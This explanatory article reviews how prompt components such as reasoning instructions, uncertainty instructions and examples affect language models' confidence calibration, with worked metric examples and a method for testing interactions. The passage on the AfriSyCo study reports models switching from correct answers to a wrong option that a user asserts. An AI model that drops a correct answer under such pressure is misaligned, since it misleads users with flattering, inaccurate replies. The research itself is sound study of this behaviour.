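# How combined prompt instructions affect the calibration of language model judgements

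## What does it mean for a language model's judgement to be calibrated?

A person or system is calibrated when it judges as strongly as it should. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. The same idea applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use to answer questions, grade work and forecast events. A model can attach a degree of confidence to its answer, and that confidence depends partly on the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model.

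*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows how a prompt can request a percentage along with an answer, using the question "Which one is bigger, 9.8 or 9.10?" and the possible reply "9.8, 80%". The plain prompt instructs the model to read the question carefully, analyse it step by step, and report how likely it believes its answer to be correct. A more cautious version adds one sentence instructing the model to "assign low confidence to most of your answers". If the reply then became "9.8, 55%" (the 55% is an invented figure), only the extra sentence could account for the lower percentage, because the model and its answer would be the same.

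That sentence is a prompt component, a part of a prompt that its writer can add or leave out. The plain prompt already contains others, such as the request to work step by step. Three kinds matter here. Reasoning prompts ask for intermediate steps before the answer, sometimes by including a chain-of-thought exemplar, a worked example that shows the reasoning. Uncertainty instructions ask the model to consider or express its uncertainty. Perspective-taking components ask it to judge as somebody else would, or to consider what another person knows and wants. The kinds overlap. For example, an instruction to imagine several things a speaker might have meant involves both uncertainty and perspective.

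Researchers use the word "calibration" for at least three different comparisons, and whether 55% is better than 80% depends on which one they make.

### Accuracy, human ratings and internal confidence

The most common standard is accuracy. About 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. This standard applies to a set of answers, so the question about 9.8 and 9.10 cannot show on its own whether a model is calibrated. The right answer is 9.8, but 55% might still be the better confidence figure if the model gets only about half of such questions right.

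Many judgements, such as how competent a speaker seems, have no correct answer to check against, but a model's ratings can be compared with people's. In *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, Mühlenbernd (2026) asked models to rate a speaker who reports that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500", either to an insurance agent or to a friend who is thinking of buying one. In an earlier experiment, 371 people had given ratings on seven-point scales. They found precise speakers more competent than approximate ones, and the difference was larger where the situation called for precision. If people rate the precise speaker one point higher than the approximate one, and a model rates the precise speaker two points higher, the model's effect has the right direction but is twice as large as the human one. Magnitude calibration is how closely the two sizes match, and Mühlenbernd's measures of it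 start from the ratio of the model's effect to the human one. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got the direction of every significant human effect right, but they differed widely in how far they missed the size.

The remaining standard, faithful calibration, requires a model's wording to match its internal confidence in a claim, whether or not the claim is true. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue that a model equally likely to output two contradictory answers to a question should hedge its reply. Their measure is the gap between the model's internal confidence and the decisiveness of its wording, so it penalises too much hedging as well as too little. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) call the usual shortfall a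 "faithfulness gap", in which a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly but states each one without hedging.

For a reply with a single claim, the faithfulness score is 1 minus the absolute difference between decisiveness and internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking GPT-4o-mini who produced the film *Yuva*. The model answered "A.R. Rahman" without qualification, so its decisiveness was 1.0. Several of 20 further replies to the same question named other people, and internal confidence was 0.40. The faithfulness score is therefore also 0.40.

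The method can penalize a model for consistently admitting ignorance. Asked who wrote *The New Troy*, the same model replied in nearly every sample that the author was uncertain. This consistency counted as an internal confidence of 1.0, so the reply was marked down for hedging.

### Why a gain on one standard need not carry over

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, and always states it without hedging, has perfect faithful calibration because its expressed confidence matches its consistency. Measured against accuracy, though, it is about as poorly calibrated as it could be. An instruction that makes the model hedge would bring its expressed confidence closer to its accuracy but make it less faithful.

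Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and correlated each model's faithfulness with the gap between its internal confidence and its accuracy. For nine models, the correlation was between -0.25 and 0.25. Six of the other seven had a positive correlation, which means that higher faithfulness went with a larger gap.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the confidence that 30 models wrote down with the probability they assigned to their own answers. It tests separately whether the two are correlated, whether they are close in value, and whether the written confidence matches accuracy. On individual questions, the two were barely correlated, with an average correlation of 0.135. The correlation was slightly higher in models with extra training to follow instructions than in models without it (0.17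 against 0.12, just short of statistical significance), but their written confidence was further from their accuracy, by 0.29 on average against 0.19. "Better aligned" can therefore refer to different measures, and a model can do better on one and worse on another.

Magnitude calibration differs even more from the calibration of stated probabilities. If a prompt reduces a model's exaggerated ratings of a speaker's competence, that is no evidence about whether the model's percentages on trivia questions match how often its answers are correct, because the two tests use different scales and benchmarks. Two studies that both report that a prompt "improved calibration" should be counted as two pieces of evidence only after checking that they measured the same thing.

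### How to get a confidence out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Stated confidence, which papers usually call "verbalized confidence", is a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes in its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". This works with any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings outsiders can't see. A variant gives a finished answer back to the model and asks how likely it is to be true.

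The confidence a model reports depends on how the question is phrased. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate them again under prompts with the same meaning. One prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, another for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. An application that accepts answers above 0.8 and sends the rest to a human would have treated those answers differently only because of the phrasing. Reported confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) pairs prompts in which an answer appears as the model's own earlier reply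 with prompts in which the user supplies it, and Kim and Kang summarise the result as greater confidence in answers presented as the model's own.

A model can also express confidence in words such as "probably" or "might", which a second model then scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models on a hard multiple-choice test and found that these scores tracked correctness better than the confidence the models stated as numbers. For the smallest models, some of that success is spurious because they often ignored the required format, which the second model scored as uncertainty, and badly formatted answers tended to be wrong.

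Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To score an answer of several tokens, researchers commonly take the geometric mean of their probabilities, so that long answers do not score lower merely because they are long. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. This method requires access to the model's output distribution, which not every company provides. The same answer also receives a different token probability after a different prompt, so the score is not a neutral measure of a fixed internal state.

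Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often the answer recurs. This needs no special access to the model, but it takes several times as much computation, and a model can be consistently wrong. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question and found that all three repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. These numbers are small, but they show why agreement is a reasonable proxy for a model's internal confidence but a poor guide to whether its answer is true.

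### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Once each answer has a confidence and a mark of right or wrong, three measures do most of the work in the literature.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

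Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ the number overall. Lower is better.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Again lower is better.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it does not change if a prompt halves every confidence.

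Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and six are right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 90% group and zero in the 60% group, so ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for a total of 3.3. Each right answer at 60% contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for a total of 2.4. The Brier score is the sum, 5.7, divided by twenty answers, or 0.285. AUROC is 0.5, because an answer at 90% is no more likely to be right than one at 60%.

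If we add a component to the prompt that makes the model write 60% every time but doesn't change its answers, ECE falls from 0.15 to zero, because twelve of the twenty answers (60%) are right. Calibration is now perfect by that measure, but AUROC is still 0.5, so the model's confidence remains useless for picking out the errors.

In a different set of twenty answers, the model again gives ten answers 90% confidence and ten 60%, and twelve are right. Its confidence would be useful here because nine of the right answers are in the 90% group and only three are in the 60% group.

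| Answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90%, six right; ten at 60%, six right | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| Twenty at 60%, twelve right | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 90%, nine right; ten at 60%, three right | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.81 |

ECE ranks the last row level with the first and behind the second, although the last is the only one in which confidence carries any information about which answers to trust. The Brier score puts it in front. The reason is that the Brier score contains two things at once. For a group of answers that share a confidence $c$, of which a fraction $a$ are right, it equals

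$$(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term measures how far the model's confidence is from how often it is right. The second depends on how well that confidence sorts answers into mostly right and mostly wrong groups. Writing 60% every time removes the first term but does not reduce the second, so the Brier score falls only to 0.24.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, made the same argument with a simulation of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers. A predictor that always reported 0.5, the average accuracy, had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. Unlike the Brier score, ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can get the best possible score without reporting the true probabilities. AUROC can also mislead. Another simulated predictor based its scores only on each question's difficulty and ignored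 the answer. It still reached an AUROC of 0.83, although it could not tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

Any mistakes in the answer key also affect all of these measures. When Meyer and colleagues checked their models' apparent errors by hand, measured accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.91 for DeepSeek Flash and from 0.88 to 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 5. Until someone corrects the key, a right answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence.

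In real data too, one set of confidence ratings can be better than another in level but worse in discrimination. In the same trivia test, the confidence that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote alongside its answers had a lower ECE than the ratings it gave them afterwards (0.048 against 0.075), but the later ratings had a higher AUROC (0.959 against 0.937). Neither difference is secure, because there were only eight errors. The contrast was starker in the larger study by Zhang and colleagues, where criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks at the start of a prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability.

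## How can one tell whether two prompt components help or interfere?

Suppose a developer finds that a worked example and an instruction to weigh uncertainty each reduce a model's calibration error. To learn whether both still help when combined, the developer has to run four prompts in a two-by-two design: one with neither component, one with only the worked example (A), one with only the instruction (B), and one with both.

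Let $E_0$, $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_{AB}$ be the four error scores, on a measure such as ECE where lower is better. If each component has the same effect in company as it has alone, the combined prompt should score

$$\text{additive prediction} = E_A + E_B - E_0$$

The interaction is how far the real result departs from that:

$$\text{interaction} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B + E_0$$

A positive value means that the components interfere, producing more error together than their separate effects predict. A negative value means that they produce less error than predicted. For a score where higher is better, such as accuracy, the signs swap.

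*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested all four combinations of two prompt components. It took 1,415 cases in which one of seven open-weight models had correctly answered a question in an African language, then sent a follow-up message naming a wrong option. The message called that option either possibly correct or definitely correct, and either did or did not ask the model to verify independently. When the message only suggested the wrong option and didn't ask for verification, models picked it 54.1% of the time. Calling it correct raised this to 74.7%, while adding the request to verify to the suggestion lowered it to 26.8%. If the two effects simply added, using both would give 47.4%, but the actual rate was 67.0%, about 20 points higher. The request to verify cut errors by 27 points after a suggestion but by only 8 after an assertion. The study measured answer switching rather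 than calibration, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

### Baseline, best single component and additive prediction

Papers often merge three comparisons that test different things. If the combined prompt beats the baseline, it is better than adding nothing. If it beats the best single component, the other component is worth keeping. Only a comparison with the additive prediction, which sums the components' separate effects, tests for interference. The invented errors below, in percentage points, show how the three comparisons can lead to different conclusions.

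| Case | Neither | A | B | Both | Additive prediction | Beats baseline? | Beats best single? | Beats prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B helps less once A is there | 25 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| B is harmful | 25 | 15 | 30 | 18 | 20 | yes | no | yes |
| B helps alone but hurts with A | 25 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 10 | yes | no | no |

A developer who compared the combined prompt only with the baseline would be satisfied in all three cases. Where B is harmful, it should be dropped, but it doesn't interfere with A, because it adds 5 points of error alone and only 3 with A. Where B helps less with A than alone, the combined prompt is the best of the four but still does worse than predicted. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this second kind, in which GPT-4o-mini solved 84.8% of problems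 with a combined prompt, compared with 73.8% at baseline, 82.9% with the best single component and a predicted 87.8%.

Pharmacologists have argued about the same comparisons for decades. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, warn against confusing synergy (how far two drugs depart from an expected joint effect) with efficacy (how well the combination works). They also show that the expected effect depends on the reference model. Under one popular model, Bliss independence, each drug acts only on what the other leaves over, so two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ should combine to $y_1 + y_2 - y_1y_2$. In the top row of the table, A removes 40% of the error and B removes 20%, so under Bliss they should together remove 52% and leave 12 points, which is the result in the table. The combination therefore interferes by 2 points under the additive prediction but not under Bliss.

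Neither model is right for every case. A 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, settled for asking researchers to name the model they used, which is a reasonable minimum for prompt studies too.

### How overshoot can look like interference

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly but states 85% confidence, which is 25 points too high. Suppose also that components A and B each lower its stated confidence by 20 points without changing its answers.

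| Prompt | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Error (absolute gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85% | +25 | 25 |
| A alone | 65% | +5 | 5 |
| B alone | 65% | +5 | 5 |
| Both | 45% | −15 | 15 |
| Additive prediction | 45% | −15 | −15 |

Each component alone lowers the model's confidence by 20 points, from 85% to 65%, and cuts the error from 25 to 5. Together they lower confidence by 40 points, to 45%, so their effects on confidence add. The model has gone from overconfident to underconfident, but the error is an absolute gap and doesn't show the change of direction. With both components the error is 15, three times as large as with one, and the interaction formula gives +30, which looks like severe interference. The formula compares that error with an additive prediction of −15, which no prompt could achieve because an absolute gap can't be negative.

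The combined prompt is worse than either component alone and is unsuitable for deployment, but this doesn't show that the components disrupt each other. A milder version of either one might work well in combination. The same can happen with Mühlenbernd's ratio of a model's effect to the human one. If the model's effect is twice the human size and each of two components halves it, both together leave it at half the human size.

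The Brier score has the problem even without overshoot. If A lowers every stated probability by $a$, B lowers it by $b$, and the answers stay the same, the interaction in the Brier score is exactly $2ab$. For the two 20-point shifts above, it is 0.08. Two 10-point shifts would take confidence from 85% to 75% and then 65%, still above the accuracy of 60%, and the interaction would be 0.02. The first reduction improves the score more than the second because the score squares errors and the first reduction starts from a larger gap.

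### Effects that add in log-odds do not add in percentage points

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They are zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, and have no upper or lower limit. Suppose that A and B each lower a model's log-odds by 1, whether used alone or together. Starting from 90%, one component lowers confidence to about 77%, a drop of 13 points, and adding the other lowers it to about 55%, a further drop of 22 points. Adding the two components' separate effects in percentage points would predict 64% for the combined prompt, so there would appear to be an interaction of about −9 points. Starting from 50%, the discrepancy reverses. One component lowers confidence to 27% and both lower it to 12%, but the prediction in percentage points is 4%.

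There is some evidence that language models combine influences by adding them in log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say things typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. They varied the number of examples in the prompt, up to 128, and also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the persona. A mathematical model that adds the two influences in log-odds predicted held-out answer probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98. This is strong evidence that yes-or-no token probabilities follow the rule, but it doesn't establish that the percentages a language model writes down do too.

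Psychologists have encountered this problem in studies of human judgement. People rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, and the effect is usually largest for statements they are unsure about. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that repetition could have a constant effect on a latent scale similar to log-odds. The apparent interaction with plausibility may come only from converting that scale to probabilities.

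*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the general rule that any non-linear rescaling of an additive outcome creates an interaction, which can be detected with enough data. If a factor raises the outcome in one condition and lowers it in another, the interaction survives every rescaling that preserves order. Overshoot can still produce such a reversal in the error, because the absolute gap does not preserve the order of the confidences it is computed from. This is the case in the example above, where B lowers the error without A and raises it with A.

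The interaction is worth computing on both scales. In the four rates from Awuni and colleagues, the request to verify lowers the log-odds of picking the wrong option by 1.17 after a suggestion but by only 0.37 after an assertion. If it lowered them by 1.17 in both cases, the combined message would produce a wrong-option rate of 48%. That is almost the same as the earlier prediction and still far from the observed 67%, so the interaction remains on the log-odds scale. A more drastic rescaling might remove it, since the request helped in both conditions.

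### What a sound test needs

All four prompts should run on the same items, because easier questions in one cell can look like an interaction. If the items are related, the analysis must account for that. The 1,415 cases in *AfriSyCo* came from only 100 source questions in six languages, so the paper resampled whole source questions to compute its intervals. The items also need pass rates that can rise or fall noticeably. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) crossed worked examples with reference notes on 56 tasks. With no added guidance, models passed more than 80% of the time on 28 tasks and less than 30% on 11, which left 17 where a difference could easily show.

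The interaction needs its own confidence interval. B may have a significant effect without A but not with it, even when the two effects hardly differ, so this pattern alone doesn't show that A has blocked B. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a review of neuroscience articles that found this error in about half of those with a factorial design. Awuni and colleagues report an interaction of 19.7 points, with a 95% interval from 17.5 to 22.0. Huang reports an interaction of −0.8 points without an interval, and acknowledges that the study could not rule out average effects of 1 to 3 points, so this result is weak evidence that the components don't interact.

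Estimating an interaction also takes far more data than estimating a main effect, which is the effect of one component averaged over the presence and absence of the other. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, the interaction estimate has twice the standard error when the data are balanced, so matching the precision of the main effect takes four times the sample. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it equally well takes 16 times the sample.

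If the developer picked A and B because they scored well, the test should use items that weren't used to select them. The best of several prompts on a given set of questions usually owes part of its lead to luck, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls the "winner's curse". *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that selected prompt rewrites gained less on held-out items than on the items used to select them, and the difference was about what sampling noise implied.

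In a two-by-two design, choosing versions of A and B that scored well by luck can make the components appear to interfere when they don't. Suppose the baseline error is 25 and each component alone truly lowers it to 20, so the two together should give 15. If the chosen versions each scored 17 by luck, the additive prediction falls to 9. A combined prompt without that luck scores 15, which looks like 6 points of interference. Held-out scoring can remove nearly all of this selection bias. A procedure in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) came within 0.1 percentage points of the right value on average across the budgets tested.

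Making a prompt longer can change results whatever text is added. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), meaningless filler such as spaces and full stops raised accuracy by up to 12.4 points, while long runs of padding badly hurt most of the models. Suppose adding any text lowers the error by 4 points, and adding more has no further effect. A alone, B alone and the combined prompt then each get the same 4-point reduction. The formula counts that reduction twice when it adds the separate effects of A and B, so the result is 4 points of interference even if the components don't affect each other. Replacing each missing component with filler of the same length keeps all four prompts equally long and removes this false interference.

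The filler should resemble an instruction. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an instruction against a reasoning bias, and its control was a reminder to give a clear, properly formatted answer. Huang's filler was guidance on office supplies, within 1% of the length of the relevant guidance. Models passed 66.9% of tasks with the filler, 67.5% with the relevant guidance and 68.3% with no added text, and none of these differences was reliable. Irrelevant instructions might still affect a model, so it helps to test a prompt with no added text as well.

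Each component should be tested in more than one wording. Awuni and colleagues used three wordings, and the average effect of calling the wrong option correct ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points. When they resampled the wordings as well as the questions, the interval for that effect widened from 28.4–32.3 to 20.7–42.0. The interaction varied less, between 16.5 and 22.7 points. In experiments on stated confidence, the wording of the question that asks for confidence also matters. When Xia and colleagues reworded that question in seven ways, the confidence figures varied more than when they reworded the prompt for the answer. The confidence question should therefore be identical in all four cells, and ideally the experiment should be repeated with another version of it.

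Order can matter as much as wording. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) had a model score 16 summaries at once, with added instructions to give qualities such as length or formality more or less weight. The resulting score changes correlated at 0.68 between runs that kept the summaries in the same order, but at only 0.32 between runs with different orders. Averaging over eight orders raised the correlation to 0.78. The study varied the order of the summaries, not the instructions, but a test of two components should likewise put A before B in some prompts and B before A in others. With three wordings of each component and both orders, the four cells (neither component, A alone, B alone and both) require 25 prompts, before any filler is added. A full test of many components is impractical, since 15 of them allow 32,768 combinations. *TCARD* (2026) offers a way to screen 15 candidates using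 a selection of prompts that each contain exactly three.

Each cell also needs a signed measure of bias beside its error score, and the simplest is average confidence minus accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning and on spotting hallucinations, but underconfident on the science and English questions they answered best. An instruction that lowers confidence by the same amount everywhere would therefore reduce the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence. Signed bias cannot replace the error score, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) provides a check for this. If a signed version of ECE is smaller in size than ECE, the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at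 others. If the two are equal in size in every cell, and the sign flips only when both components are present, the two components together have probably overcorrected.

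## What does prompting for step-by-step reasoning do to calibration?

Models usually answer more accurately when they reason first, especially on problems with several steps. Studies disagree about the effect on calibration. Some found that reasoning brought a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, while others found that it made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use the term "chain of thought" for four different things.

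### Four meanings of "chain of thought"

The simplest way to prompt for step-by-step reasoning is with an instruction such as "analyse the question step by step". Reasoning can lower a model's confidence by revealing a difficulty, such as a second plausible answer. It can also raise confidence without improving the answer, because whatever the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. For example, after several sentences that point to 1958, the model is likely to write "1958" next, whether or not it is right.

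A chain-of-thought example shows the model step-by-step reasoning instead of asking for it. It also shows what an answer should look like and how confident to sound. An example that goes straight to its answer and states 95% confidence may lead the model to do the same, while one that first considers an alternative answer may make it more cautious.

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning without being prompted to. The training commonly rewards correct final answers, which encourages the model to check its work but doesn't require it to state its confidence accurately. Because this reasoning comes from training rather than the prompt, comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't show how adding "think step by step" to a prompt affects calibration.

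A model that acts as a judge may see the reasoning behind an answer it did not write. That reasoning could expose a mistake and lower the judge's confidence in the answer, or it could lead the judge to accept a wrong one.

### What examples do to confidence and accuracy

Early evidence came from models with no special training in reasoning. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave Meta's LLaMA models up to eight examples and measured confidence by token probability. When the 30-billion-parameter model sorted news stories by topic, a single example raised its average confidence from 21% to 82% and its accuracy from 37% to 83%. ECE fell from 0.261 to 0.043 because confidence and accuracy became almost equal.

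The same model's calibration worsened at first when it labelled film reviews as positive or negative. One example raised accuracy from 61% to 93%, but it also raised ECE from 0.083 to 0.163. Most of that error came from answers that deserved more confidence than they got, because overconfidence can contribute at most 0.07 to ECE when 93% of answers are right. With eight examples, accuracy reached 96% and ECE returned to 0.080. The variety of the examples also mattered. In a test on the same task with the smallest LLaMA model, eight different examples gave 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064, while one example repeated eight times gave 82% and 0.111.

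For harder questions, the examples included explanations. On OpenBook QA, a set of science questions, ECE rose from 0.036 with no examples to 0.231 with one and 0.191 with eight, while accuracy rose from 39% to 56% and then 66%. Results on two other reasoning datasets were similar, but on a fourth, StrategyQA, ECE fell. The paper concludes that chain-of-thought prompting can harm calibration, but it compares prompts containing explained examples with prompts containing no examples, so it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the examples. Without examples, ECE was low because the model was wrong on most questions and its confidence was correspondingly low.

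### Reasoning that considers alternatives

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that reasoning improves calibration. The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about the question, then about its own confidence, and then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure.

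Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement in calibration. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the ordinary model Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built from the same base, answered 72% and 73% correctly, but their ECEs were 0.129 and 0.042. Their AUROCs differed much less (0.769 and 0.782), so most of the gain on this dataset came from the level of confidence rather than from better separation of right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% or 95% confidence bins.

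In the published tables, the main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every dataset, which suggests a copying error. Leaving one out would still give 27 wins in 30. But Qwen3's reasoning can be switched on and off, so it provided the only comparison of the same model with and without reasoning, and that comparison is now uncertain.

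Yoon and colleagues also edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to find out which parts mattered for calibration. They had GPT-4.1 remove the passages that explored alternatives or backtracked, leaving a direct argument for the final answer. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, where accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%.

| Reasoning left in place | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
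| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Reasoning edited into a straight argument for the answer gave slightly worse ECE than no reasoning, but it still helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones. The edit removed both the changes of direction and the evidence against the answer, so either removal could explain the worse ECE. Explicit reasoning about confidence contributed little. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but improved its AUROC, because it then used almost only two confidence levels, 95% for answers that were mostly right and 65% for answers that were mostly wrong.

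In another test, Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at several points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models became better calibrated as they reasoned, but the ordinary models didn't. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before they had done any reasoning. An instruction to reason may therefore do little to improve the calibration of an ordinary model that reasons without backtracking or considering alternatives.

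The researchers gave three ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three models on both sets of factual questions, but the size of the gain varied a lot. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while EXAONE-3.5's fell only from 0.118 to 0.096. Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points and fell in several cases, so it can't account for the improvement. This is good evidence that examples of reasoning can improve calibration, at least on short factual questions. The examples combined considering alternatives, backtracking and hedging, so the experiment doesn't isolate what made them work.

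### Does more reasoning help further?

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They conclude in the abstract that deeper reasoning made models more overconfident, but their detailed results are mixed. They tested four reasoning models, which often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and varied the amount of reasoning for two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Averaged over those two, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On StrategyQA, little changed. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

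A likely reason is that a model can work out the answer to a physics problem but not a date it never learned, so further reasoning about the date only produces more text in support of a guess. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found something similar when models judged how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models picked the experts' confidence level 48.7% of the time, against 89.3% for a system that could search for evidence. The models were scored against expert opinion rather than the truth of the statements, so this is a different kind of calibration from the one in Mei's study.

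Asking a reasoning model to think step by step has little effect on its calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Mei and colleagues, reports that neither a step-by-step instruction nor a request for confidence at each step did better than a basic prompt. Calibration also did not necessarily improve when Yoon and colleagues added the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue reasoning.

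*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) should carry almost no weight as evidence for its claim that long reasoning induces overconfidence. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions, its reported ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy, which is the opposite of what the paper argues. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every level of reasoning, which is impossible if ECE is 0.015, because ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

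Results from newer models are mixed too. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on 200 multiple-choice questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, but did not improve further at high effort, where it was 0.121. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the initial improvement may partly reflect more accurate answers rather than better calibration.

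*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. Confidence often became more accurate after solving, but on logic problems Claude's confidence moved further from its accuracy (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and became less useful for finding errors (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695). The two ratings don't quite measure the same judgement, though. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning concerns whether the model can solve the question, whereas confidence afterwards concerns one particular answer.

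Two studies of numerical estimates also have conflicting results. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested forecasts and found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, though GPT-5.1 improved very little.

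### Do the task, model and measure explain the conflict?

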